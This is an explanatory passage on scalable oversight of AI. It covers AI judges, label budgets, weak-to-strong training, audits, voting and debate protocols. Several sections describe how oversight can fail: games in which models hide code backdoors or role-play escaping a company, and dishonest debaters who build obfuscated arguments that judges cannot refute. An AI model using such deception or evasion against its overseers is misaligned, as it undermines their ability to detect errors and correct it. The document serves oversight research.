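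Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer may be better. Mahmoud and colleagues found that most of the improvement came on criteria that cover only whether something is present, and the gains came with longer answers that contained more claims. Criteria for accuracy and conciseness might help, but someone has to come up with them.

A judge may also favour answers from its own model or a close relative. Mahmoud and colleagues and *Rubric Dropout* both guarded against this by checking results with models from other families. Self-judging can still work. When Lee and colleagues had a model score its own answers in helpful conversations during training, human evaluators preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. But Qwen3-8B gained little when Ye and Benton trained it to write stories using a judge based on the same model.

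### Human labels are biased too

Human labels are noisy and contain systematic errors. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of the Reddit comparisons, about as often as PaLM 2 agreed with them. The comparison favours PaLM 2, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the labeller had been confident. The three panel models in Mahmoud and colleagues' study matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other.

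People also favour longer answers. The models that Lee and colleagues trained wrote summaries over 20% longer than the starting model's. Adjusting for length reduced evaluators' preference for the AI-trained model over the starting model from 71% to 59%, and for the human-trained model from 73% to 61%. The crowdworkers who rewarded evasive answers were arguably making a shared mistake too, which the researchers later regretted.

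In the calculation above, if people chose the better short answer 45% of the time instead of 60%, more human labels would also train the reward model to prefer the worse answer. Human labels are worth their higher price only where people are right more often than wrong and the AI judge isn't. The committees in the study by Shi and colleagues corrected some of an AI model's errors, and it would make sense to have people judge cases like these if developers could identify them in advance.

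### What carries over to amplification

The judges in these experiments assessed finished answers. An AI overseer in amplification would also have to choose subquestions and weigh the subanswers.

A rubric already splits the question "Is this a good answer?" into smaller ones. Developers could have a judge compare two proposed lists of subquestions the way it compares two responses, and show it the lists in both orders. Given the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found, each subquestion should probably cover a single point. A judge asked whether a design is cheap to build and maintain might answer yes after checking only the construction cost.

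The bigger risk is that the AI leaves out a subquestion, such as which riders a design serves badly. This error would be systematic, so collecting more transcripts from the same overseer won't fix it, and a stronger judge may miss it if the rubric doesn't mention those riders.

Value judgments are even harder to hand over. A principle such as "prefer the design that offers better value" doesn't specify how much an hour of commuting time is worth, so the AI would use whatever figure it had picked up in training. People could write "$15 an hour" into the principles, but they would need similar rules for noise, safety, disruption and every other trade-off, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Constitutional AI worked with 16 short principles partly because the judge already had a good idea of what people consider harmful. Bai and colleagues note that such principles contain very little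 information and therefore deserve careful study, and they think a larger group of people should develop them in future.

As a compromise, an AI could choose the subquestions while people give the final answers. In the example run, this would reduce human decisions from 5 million to 1 million. At two minutes each, the work would fall from 167,000 hours to about 33,000. The real saving would be smaller, because each person would have to read four unfamiliar subquestions and their answers before deciding, and would need extra time to check whether an important subquestion was missing.

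## Combining a few human labels with many from a weaker overseer

Developers can divide the work by type of decision, with an AI choosing the subquestions and people giving the final answers. They can also divide it by case, paying for accurate human labels on a few answers and getting cheaper labels from a weaker overseer on many more. If an accurate label costs $1 and a weak one costs 10 cents, $1,000 buys 1,000 accurate labels, 10,000 weak ones, or a mixture such as 500 accurate and 5,000 weak. The developers should keep moving money towards whichever kind improves the model more per extra dollar, but they don't know in advance which that is.

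### Labels of increasing cost

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed using a series of increasingly expensive labels instead of a single kind. Suppose X has answered 100,000 transit questions, and the developers have three overseers to choose from. The first two prices below are Lee and colleagues' 2023 prices. The third assumes ten minutes of work at $30 an hour.

| Overseer | Answers labelled | Price per label | Cost |
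|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 100,000 | $0.06 | $6,000 |
| Person working alone | 10,000 | $0.67 | $6,700 |
| Person working with copies of X | 1,000 | $5.00 | $5,000 |

The three sets of labels cost $17,700 in total, whereas having the amplified human label every answer would cost $500,000. If the last 1,000 answers have all three labels, a reward model can learn from them when to trust the cheaper two. The proportions are invented. But if the AI judge and the person working alone both miss the same problem, only the amplified human's labels on those 1,000 answers can reveal it.

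*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Buck Shlegeris, 2024) argues that people often neglect the possibility that the most expensive labels deserve more of the budget. If larger models learn more from each label, the best way to train very powerful ones might be to collect far fewer labels and spend far more on each.

Shlegeris thinks a central problem in oversight is that an AI will take many actions, each of which a person could assess with enough time. He considers this more central than the problem people often describe, which is that some actions are too subtle for any human to understand. In one example from the discussion of his essay, an AI agent submits a change to a codebase. To tell whether the change adds a security flaw, a reviewer might need to understand the surrounding code, the agent's tests and everything the agent did along the way. Developers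 therefore have to decide how much human time to spend on each action, and that decision determines which problems they can catch.

For example, 10,000 hours of human time could produce 300,000 two-minute labels or 1,000 ten-hour ones. A person with two minutes can check whether a transit recommendation mentions maintenance costs, but a person with ten hours might be able to rebuild the ridership forecast and find out whether it is wrong.

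Shlegeris also distinguishes the number of labels a budget can buy from the time each label takes to arrive. Training that updates the model continuously works less well when labels arrive late, especially in iterated amplification, because X may have changed by the time a ten-hour label is ready. His argument depends on how much large models learn from each label, and he calls for research on this.

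### Three ways to spend a budget

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested the trade-off on questions with two possible answers. The weak labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and the accurate labels were the datasets' own correct answers. The researchers trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the weak labels and then on accurate labels for different questions. In their main comparison, they priced an accurate label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents.

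The table shows the best results for each budget, averaged over three sets of questions about everyday situations and reading. In the third column, each question's prompt included two answered examples.

| Budget | Accuracy, training only | Accuracy with examples in the prompt | Best share of weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
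| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. With a small budget, developers can't afford enough labels of either kind to finish training, so they should buy only weak ones. With a large budget, they can afford enough accurate labels and should buy only accurate ones. In between, they can afford to finish training on weak labels but not on accurate ones, and a mixture works best. The boundaries depend on the task. Averaged over five sets of questions, buying no weak labels was already best at a budget of about $1,000.

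The table gives weak labels as a percentage of all labels, which overstates their share of the spending. At $257, 90% of the labels were weak. That means about 1,200 weak labels for $122 and 135 accurate ones for $135, so roughly half the money was spent on accurate labels. At $1,025, weak labels accounted for about 4% of the spending.

The two examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at no extra labelling cost, probably by clarifying the task. Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the training labels but little on whether the answers in the prompt examples were correct. Using the model's uncertainty to choose which questions got accurate labels added 2 points at the $257 budget and nothing at the others.

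The experiment gives some support to Shlegeris. On a broad test of knowledge, 256 or even 1,024 accurate labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but they brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten labels. That result is harder to interpret because OpenAI's training service works differently and the model may already have been trained on similar questions. Mallen and Belrose call the evidence weak, but it suggests that larger models need fewer accurate labels and so benefit less from weak ones.

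The budgets don't include the cost of the small model's training data. The model could supply weak labels only because it had trained on 8,000 correct answers to the same kind of question. At $1 each, those answers would cost $8,000, nearly twice the largest budget in the table. Developers avoid this cost if they start with a judge that works from written instructions, but not if they have to train H' on human transcripts.

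The models had also probably already learned most of the answers, so a few labels were enough to specify the task. A model may likewise have learned the answers to many subquestions about costs or ridership, but it is less clear that it has learned how this particular overseer would weigh a faster commute against a higher fare.

### Doing better than the labels

Weak labels are worth collecting partly because a model trained on them can become more accurate than the labels themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones.

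They measured the performance gap recovered, as Ye and Benton did later, but used the weak overseer's accuracy as the baseline. If the weak overseer is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 75% of the time after training on weak labels and 90% after training on correct ones, the weak labels have recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. With an extra training objective that encouraged confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues explain that the large model already has a good internal representation of the task, so it only needs the weak labels to identify which task to do. The extra objective is not a general solution, though, as Mallen and Belrose found no benefit from a version of it with Llama-3 8B.

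Results were particularly poor when the models learned to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, the task closest to what H' or a reward model has to learn in iterated amplification. So weak labels may be more useful for factual subquestions than for the value judgments that only the human can supply.

The analogy also makes the method look better than it is, for two reasons. A large model may be unable to imitate a small model's mistakes, but it has been trained on enough human writing to imitate human ones. Its training data also includes people's correct answers to similar questions, which won't be the case for questions that nobody can answer yet.

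*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2025, attributes the main limits to the weak model's errors and the training objective. It also warns that a strong model trained too long on weak labels begins to learn their mistakes. A developer should therefore use some accurate labels to decide when to stop training, and count them in the budget.

### When the overseer falls behind

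An overseer that was adequate in the first round may be too weak by the eighth, because X keeps improving. An overseer also judges better under some procedures than others. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models in place of human judges. In debate, two stronger models argued for opposing answers. In consultancy, a single stronger model argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. When the consultant's answer was as likely to be wrong as right, judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task tested, including mathematics and coding.

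Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as the gap grows. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((AI's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Each model had a general rating, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings as overseer and opponent in each of four games. A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of games. The researchers fitted lines relating the ratings in each game to the general rating, then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an AI whose general rating was 400 points higher.

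| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. It looks much better than the estimates for the other games, but a random player almost never wins those.

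The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps. Engels and colleagues use "nested oversight" to mean that a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose an AI is 300 points ahead of its overseer in some game, and the overseer would be 200 points ahead if the two had equal general ability. A single step succeeds 15% of the time. With one AI halfway between them in general ability, each of the two steps succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. With three steps, each is more likely to succeed, but the chance that all three do falls to 16%.

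Iterated amplification also takes many small steps, and the human always works with recent copies of X, so the gap should stay small. With a weaker overseer whose abilities are fixed, the gap can grow as X improves. If developers can't replace that overseer with a better one, they should probably have people provide a larger share of the labels in later rounds.

The percentages are not forecasts for real training. Engels and colleagues told the models to behave deceptively, which may differ from deception that a model learns in training. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and the models only pretended to escape from a company, which is much easier than actually escaping. In the coding game, stronger models won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked, and the flaws that worked were no harder to spot.

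### Sending the doubtful cases to people

If weak labels are wrong mostly on a recognisable minority of cases, developers can send those cases to people and keep the cheap labels for the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this with the conversation data from Bai and colleagues and the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. Their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the instructions and labels every pair of responses.
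2. A reward model trains on those labels. The developers then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
3. Where the reward model strongly disagrees with a label, the developers reverse it without asking anyone. People label the next pairs in the ranking, where the reward model has no clear preference or disagrees only slightly.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels and on the GPT-4o labels that look most reliable. The process then repeats from the ranking in step 2.

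The reward model's scores can contradict a label it was trained on because it learns the patterns that most of the labels share. If GPT-4o usually picks accurate summaries but once picked an inaccurate one, the reward model will probably give that summary a low score.

Xu and colleagues worked on a random quarter of the data. In each pass, they used human labels for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. After about six passes on the conversations and seven on the summaries, the last reward model labelled everything. This took about 9,700 human labels in total for the conversations and 6,500 for the summaries. The reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on conversations, compared with GPT-4o's 74.7%, and 88.0% on summaries, compared with 78.8%.

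They then trained a small language model on the resulting labels. The table shows the percentage of its responses that beat the starting model's, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels used in training | Conversation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| 6–7% human, chosen at random | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| 6–7% human, chosen by the procedure | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human | 55.7 | 60.2 |

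How developers mix the labels matters as much as which cases people see. Xu and colleagues counted each human label four times and left out the less reliable GPT-4o labels. In a test that started with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five passes with these two measures raised accuracy on conversations from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without these measures, the same amount of human labelling raised it only to 75.8%, because the many wrong AI labels outweighed the few human corrections.

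The claim that 6% or 7% of the human labels is enough needs a large qualification. Xu and colleagues believed that many of the human labels in the existing datasets were mistaken, so they trained a reward model on all the labels and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions (25% for conversations and 20% for summaries). They treated the corrected labels as the human ones in every experiment.

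Every original human label went into producing the standard, including the 94% that the method was meant to make unnecessary. The corrected labels also follow patterns that one reward model has already learned, so they should be easier for another reward model to predict than real people's choices. When the researchers trained on all the original labels instead, the language model won only 51.0% of the conversation comparisons. A developer's new human labels will be more like the original ones, so far more than 6% of the labels may need to come from people.

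Routing also misses errors that the weaker overseer makes consistently. If GPT-4o always ignores riders without cars, the reward model will learn to ignore them too. It will then agree strongly with GPT-4o's labels, so the procedure will treat those cases as easy and won't send them to people. Xu and colleagues do have people check a few of the labels that look most reliable, but these checks cover less than 0.1% of the dataset, or at most 161 conversations. A mistake that affected 1% of the reliable-looking labels would show up in the checks only once or twice.

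### A limit on the saving in evaluation

Developers also need labels to evaluate the trained model, and a weak overseer can save far fewer of these. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed.

Suppose people check a random sample of a model's answers, while an AI judge checks the same sample and a much larger set. The developers can use the judge to correct for a sample that happens to be unusually easy or hard:

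estimate = people's average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. Suppose people approve 91% of the sample, the judge approves 82% of it and 80% of the large set, and λ is 0.5. The sample was slightly easier than the large set, so the estimate is 91 + 0.5 × (80 − 82) = 90%. The judge is much too strict, but this doesn't matter because the formula uses only the difference between its two averages.

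If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, each trusted label is worth at most this many labels without a judge:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better under their assumptions. They also show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model, so the method can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

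If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 correct ones, then the model and the judge are each right 90% of the time. In this case ρ² is 0.44, so each trusted label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge, and the developers need 556 trusted labels instead of 1,000. The reduction is limited because half of the answers the judge rejects are correct.

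A judge that usually agrees with the truth doesn't necessarily reduce the number of trusted labels needed. If 95% of answers are correct and a judge approves 95% of answers at random, it agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time. Its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong, so the developers need as many trusted labels as they would without the judge.

A judge can even rank models in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right on every question the judge gets right and on some the judge gets wrong. Each additional correct answer contradicts the judge's, so the judge gives the most accurate model the lowest score.

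The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Each answer is either right or wrong, and the trusted labels are for a random sample.
- The method treats the judge as a black box, with no knowledge of which questions it tends to get wrong.
- The judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model.

The last assumption matters most. In an extension that also lets the judge express uncertainty, Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes only a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, the limit for this kind of estimate becomes 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four, and one that makes a tenth as many could reduce it by up to a factor of 20. A judge could be this much more accurate than the model where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge built from X would have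 no such advantage on questions that are as hard to check as to answer.

The savings were usually smaller in practice. On multiple-choice questions, strong judges reduced the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when they evaluated a much weaker model, Llama-2 7B. GPT-4's savings were also below a factor of two when it judged chatbots' responses. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. So did sorting questions into groups and estimating each group separately, but the savings still rarely exceeded the limit for the strongest models.

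Better knowledge of the judge's mistakes might help more. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of correct and mistaken approval in the estimate, and allows them to differ between kinds of output. Any gain would depend on having reliable information about those rates beforehand, and the rates may change whenever X changes.

The theorem does not limit how far weak labels can replace trusted ones in training, where a model can learn from weak labels and become more accurate than they are. But developers still need trusted labels to find out whether the training worked. To measure the accuracy of a model that is right about 90% of the time to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, they need about 860 trusted labels. A judge no better than the model could reduce this to 430 at best. Over ten rounds, at ten minutes per label, that would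 cut labeling time from about 1,440 hours to 720.

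## Auditing the substitutes with the human judgments that remain

In an audit, humans check a sample of the decisions made by a substitute, such as H' or an AI judge. A few hundred checks can measure a substitute's accuracy to within a couple of percentage points. But a substitute that makes millions of decisions may need an error rate far below one percent, which takes many more checks to confirm.

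### How many clean checks are enough

Suppose H' gets a fraction p of its decisions wrong, and a person checks n of them at random. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, developers need enough clean checks to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 checks with no errors, the developers can rule out an error rate above 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free checks, or 100 hours at two minutes each. If one of the 3,000 decisions is wrong, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.16%, and the developers need about 4,700 checks in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 0.1%.

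H' has to be much better than the bound to pass reliably. If its true error rate is 0.1%, it has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 checks without an error, and at 0.01% the chance rises to 74%. Developers shouldn't repeat a failed audit on the same H' until it passes, because with 14 attempts, an H' that is wrong 0.1% of the time has a better than even chance of passing at least once.

Human checkers also make mistakes. If they wrongly object to 1% of correct decisions, 3,000 checks produce about 30 false alarms that someone has to review again. If they notice only half of the real errors, the true bound is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and developers can't tell this from the audit. Developers could plant known errors to estimate how many people miss, but real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

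### What a small error rate does to a tree

Suppose H' made every decision in the 2,729-decision tree from the earlier example. The table shows how often it would get all of them right if its errors were independent and uncorrected.

| Error rate per decision | Clean checks needed | Hours at two minutes each | Chance of an error-free tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10 | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100 | 6.5% |
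| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10,000 | 97% |

The audit in the last row would take three times as many human judgments as the 100,000 decisions that people made in the example run with H'.

Many errors never affect the final answer, though. If each error has a 50% chance of changing the answer one level up, as in the earlier example, an error at the bottom of this tree reaches the top one time in 32. At an error rate of 0.1%, an average of 0.19 errors reach the top, so the final answer is right about 83% of the time.

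In iterated amplification, errors build up through training rather than across the whole tree, which nobody runs. X may ignore isolated mistakes by H', but it will learn repeated ones.

Checking decisions one at a time can also miss errors that involve several of them. Ought points out that each contribution can look sensible while the whole computation goes wrong, because nobody sees all of it. For example, two branches of the transit question might use different population forecasts. Ought suggested letting the human turn the tree into a record and ask subquestions about it, but warned that reasoning about a record that large may be as hard as the problems it is meant to fix. An audit should therefore include some complete transcripts as well as single decisions.

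### Combining several judgments

Because more decisions mean more chances of failure, Ought concluded that reliability has to improve along with capability. Reliability amplification means combining several judgments that are usually right into one that is right more often. If three overseers each make an error with probability ε, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

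3ε² − 2ε³

Taking the majority of three independent judgments reduces an error rate of 1% to 0.03%, and one of 0.1% to 0.0003%. At the 0.1% rate, doing this for every decision raises the chance of an error-free tree from 6.5% to 99%, but it also raises the number of judgments from 2,729 to 8,187.

For subquestions, where there may be no majority, one suggestion is to let the overseers discuss the options, approve every proposal they find acceptable, and then pick at random from those with the most approvals. This works only if good overseers can recognise each other's good proposals. If 99 possible answers are good, one is bad, and the overseers can't tell them apart, the chance of a bad answer stays at 1%. The discussion also leaves each overseer less time to think about the decision.

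A sequence of decisions is harder still. If each overseer has a different plan for splitting the transit question, choosing one overseer's first subquestion commits the group to that overseer's plan. The other two can't catch a later mistake unless they understand the plan well enough to continue it.

Voting also can't remove errors that the overseers share. Suppose each copy of H' gets 1% of decisions wrong, including 0.2% that every copy gets wrong. A majority of three is then wrong about 0.22% of the time, and adding more copies can't bring the rate below 0.2%.

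A post on *universality and security amplification* gives the example of someone who has an urge to do harm on one day in a million. In a large group of copies of that person, more than one is unlikely to have the urge at the same time, but the post warns that some situations might cause failures that aren't due to chance. Using different AI models may not help much, since their errors are often highly correlated. According to *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a system called MAKER used voting to complete a million steps without an error, but its tasks had exact rules for checking each step, which value judgments lack.

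Voting doesn't remove the need for an audit, because developers can measure the errors the copies share only by having people check decisions on which all the copies agreed. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of these decisions are wrong takes 3,000 checks that find no errors.

### Random samples in every round

Audits go out of date as H' and X change, so developers need a new one in every round. If people make 3,000 checks in each of ten rounds, the audits take 1,000 hours.

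The audit also needs a random sample, even if the developers choose training labels by expected value. Suppose H' makes 10,000 decisions and marks 1,000 of them as doubtful. It gets 100 of the doubtful ones wrong and 90 of the others, so its true error rate is 1.9%. People check half of the doubtful decisions and a tenth of the others, and find 50 errors in the first group and 9 in the second. The error rate in the checked decisions is 59 out of 1,400, or 4.2%, more than twice the true rate.

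The developers can correct for this by dividing each error by the chance that its decision would be checked. The 50 errors then count twice each and the 9 errors count ten times each, which gives 190 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 1.9%. The correction fails if some decisions have no chance of being checked. If people checked only the doubtful decisions, the audit would miss the other 90 errors.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction to choose human checks as the audit proceeds. Every item has a minimum chance of being checked, and the chance is higher where people's labels are harder to predict. Developers can look at the results after every check and stop once the estimate is precise enough. Stopping early like this with an ordinary confidence interval would make the stated confidence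 too high.

In a test on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human choices between chatbot responses, the method needed about 870 human labels on average to get a range ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. A range that wide is useful for estimating how often people prefer a model's answers, but far too imprecise for an error rate of 0.1%. The guarantee also assumes that the items and labels always come from the same distribution, so developers have to start again when the model changes.

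### Adding AI verdicts to an audit

Prediction-powered inference means correcting a large set of AI verdicts with a small set of human ones, as in the λ-weighted estimate in the previous section.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, estimate that an AI judge saves about ρ² of the human labels if it scores far more items than people do, where ρ is again the correlation between the AI's scores and people's. A judge that tends to disagree with people can also help, since a correlation of −0.6 saves 36% of the labels, just as 0.6 does.

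In comparisons of machine translation systems, the method generally worked best when both systems translated the same texts. Developers could compare this round's H' with the last one on the same questions. The judge's usefulness would then depend on how well the differences in its scores correlate with the differences in the human scores, so a judge that scores both versions too low can still be useful.

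When errors are rare, an AI judge saves fewer human labels than you might expect from its detection rate. Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, and the judge flags 2% of all decisions, including 80% of the wrong ones. The correlation between its flags and the actual errors is 0.56, which saves only 31% of the human labels. If people find no errors in their sample, the developers can't estimate the correlation and have to use the 3/n rule again. Prediction-powered inference is therefore better for tracking moderate error rates from round to round than for showing that errors are extremely rare.

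### Letting an opponent point to the error

Random checks are a slow way to find one wrong step among 10,000, since a person would have to check about 5,000 on average. In debate, one of the two opposing AI models can direct the person to the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that this can require very few human judgments. In the simplest version:

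1. One debater, Alice, writes out every step that leads to her answer.
2. The other, Bob, points to one step that he claims is wrong.
3. A person judges only that step. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

In the transit case, Bob might point to a step where Alice assumes that an old flood survey still applies to the route. The person judges that assumption and ignores the other 9,999 steps. A debate needs at most one human judgment, however long the argument is. Alice needs only slightly more computation to defend a true answer than to work it out, even if Bob has unlimited computation. People judge debates only during training. Afterwards, the developers trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

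*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a yes-or-no calculation with s simple steps, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. With 1 million steps, that is 23 bits: 20 to find the disputed step, one for its result and two for its inputs. This bound assumes debaters with unlimited computation. A step in an argument about flooding may also take much longer to judge than a step in a formal calculation, so the number of bits is a poor guide to the human hours needed.

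People also disagree about many steps, so the 2023 paper includes a version in which Alice predicts how people will vote. In its example, the debaters review studies of caffeine and learning, and Alice predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this prediction, people vote, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to it.

The number of votes doesn't depend directly on the length of the argument, but it grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final answer depends on small changes in people's judgments. A number that is "constant" in theory can therefore still be too many to collect. Even when K is 1, the protocol in the paper would need about 20 million votes on the disputed step. The protocol was probably not designed to minimise this figure, but with K = 1, Alice's prediction has to be accurate to within about 0.17 percentage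 points, and even an ordinary survey needs about 350,000 answers to be that accurate.

Both versions assume that Alice can write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge, and that the debaters can predict those judgments very accurately. The paper leaves open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some steps.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer quickly using shortcuts it learned in training, while a version of its reasoning that people can judge would be enormously long. Recursive debate tries to avoid writing out all of that reasoning. One debater, Alice, gives a few subclaims, her opponent Bob disputes one, and Alice expands only that one. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

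Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found a serious problem when they tested recursive debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the flaw. They call this an obfuscated argument. In a standard example, a very large number is the product of two unknown primes, and a quick test proves that it isn't prime. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one does, but he would have to factor the number to find out which.

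The dishonest debaters repeatedly chose a relevant subclaim that was probably true if their answer was right and about 50% likely to be true if it was wrong. After enough subclaims, they had probably included several false ones that supported their answer, without knowing which ones were false.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and only one is wrong, a person who checks 100 at random has a 10% chance of finding the error, and needs 950 checks for a 95% chance. Honest arguments can be just as long and as easy to break with one mistake, so the judge can't reject every such argument. Barnes and Christiano examined two honest arguments in which the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim to favour the honest side, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

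They believe this may limit iterated amplification as well as debate. An amplified human who splits a hard question could also get a wrong answer and have no practical way to find the subanswer responsible.

One possible remedy is for Bob to give Alice related problems whose answers he already knows. In the example, he could multiply two primes himself and ask her to find them from the product using the same method. If she can't, her claim to have checked the ranges isn't credible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives cases where this works and others where it fails.

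### Betting on the subclaims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task so that he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice splits the question into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges only the final subclaim. Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more points if the error is larger.

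Suppose Alice's transit recommendation rests on four subclaims, and one is false but nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice can claim that 75% is too low for one of them, but she knows no more than Bob about which are true, so on average she gains nothing.

But Bob can also defeat a true argument by expressing a little doubt about many subclaims. Alice can win reliably only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the subclaims become slightly less certain. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion should have at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a small number. When Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her answer even if it is true.

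The guarantee has demanding conditions. With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, guaranteeing that Alice is right more than 95% of the time requires that arguments be unstable on at most one question in about 410,000. The same limit applies to questions with subclaims that Alice can't answer. The limit on Bob's computation also grows with the number of subclaims, by a factor of about 4,000 for four subclaims and 1 billion for ten. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

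*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the method. Alice says which subclaims are true, and Bob first checks that her argument isn't too sensitive to mistakes in them. He then picks a subclaim at random, with higher probabilities for those that matter more. A person judges one claim at the end of each run. If the sensitivity is at most ρ at each of d levels, a run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

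| How the subclaims support the answer at each level | ρ | Chance of catching a false answer in one run, five levels | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 sources must agree, and Alice says all do | 2 | 1 in 30 | 90 |
| A majority must agree, and Alice says two thirds do | 4 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,070 |
| All 4 subclaims must be true | 4 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,070 |
| All 10 subclaims must be true | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

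The first row shows a large saving, since a full tree with 99 subclaims at each split would contain more than 9 billion claims at the bottom. The third row shows no saving, because a tree with four subclaims at each split has only 1,024 claims at the bottom and a person could check every one. Directed checking therefore saves the most work when a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence and could survive losing some of them. A developer could ask that the transit forecast agree with several independent sources rather than depend on a chain of steps that must all be right.

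Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking. The limit includes the questions Bob asks while looking for the flaw. If Bob can predict people's judgments and has time to go through every step, the 2023 method still needs only one real human judgment.

UK AISI's *an alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says that debate still needs good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and a guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviours. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that even honest debaters may disclose information they shouldn't.

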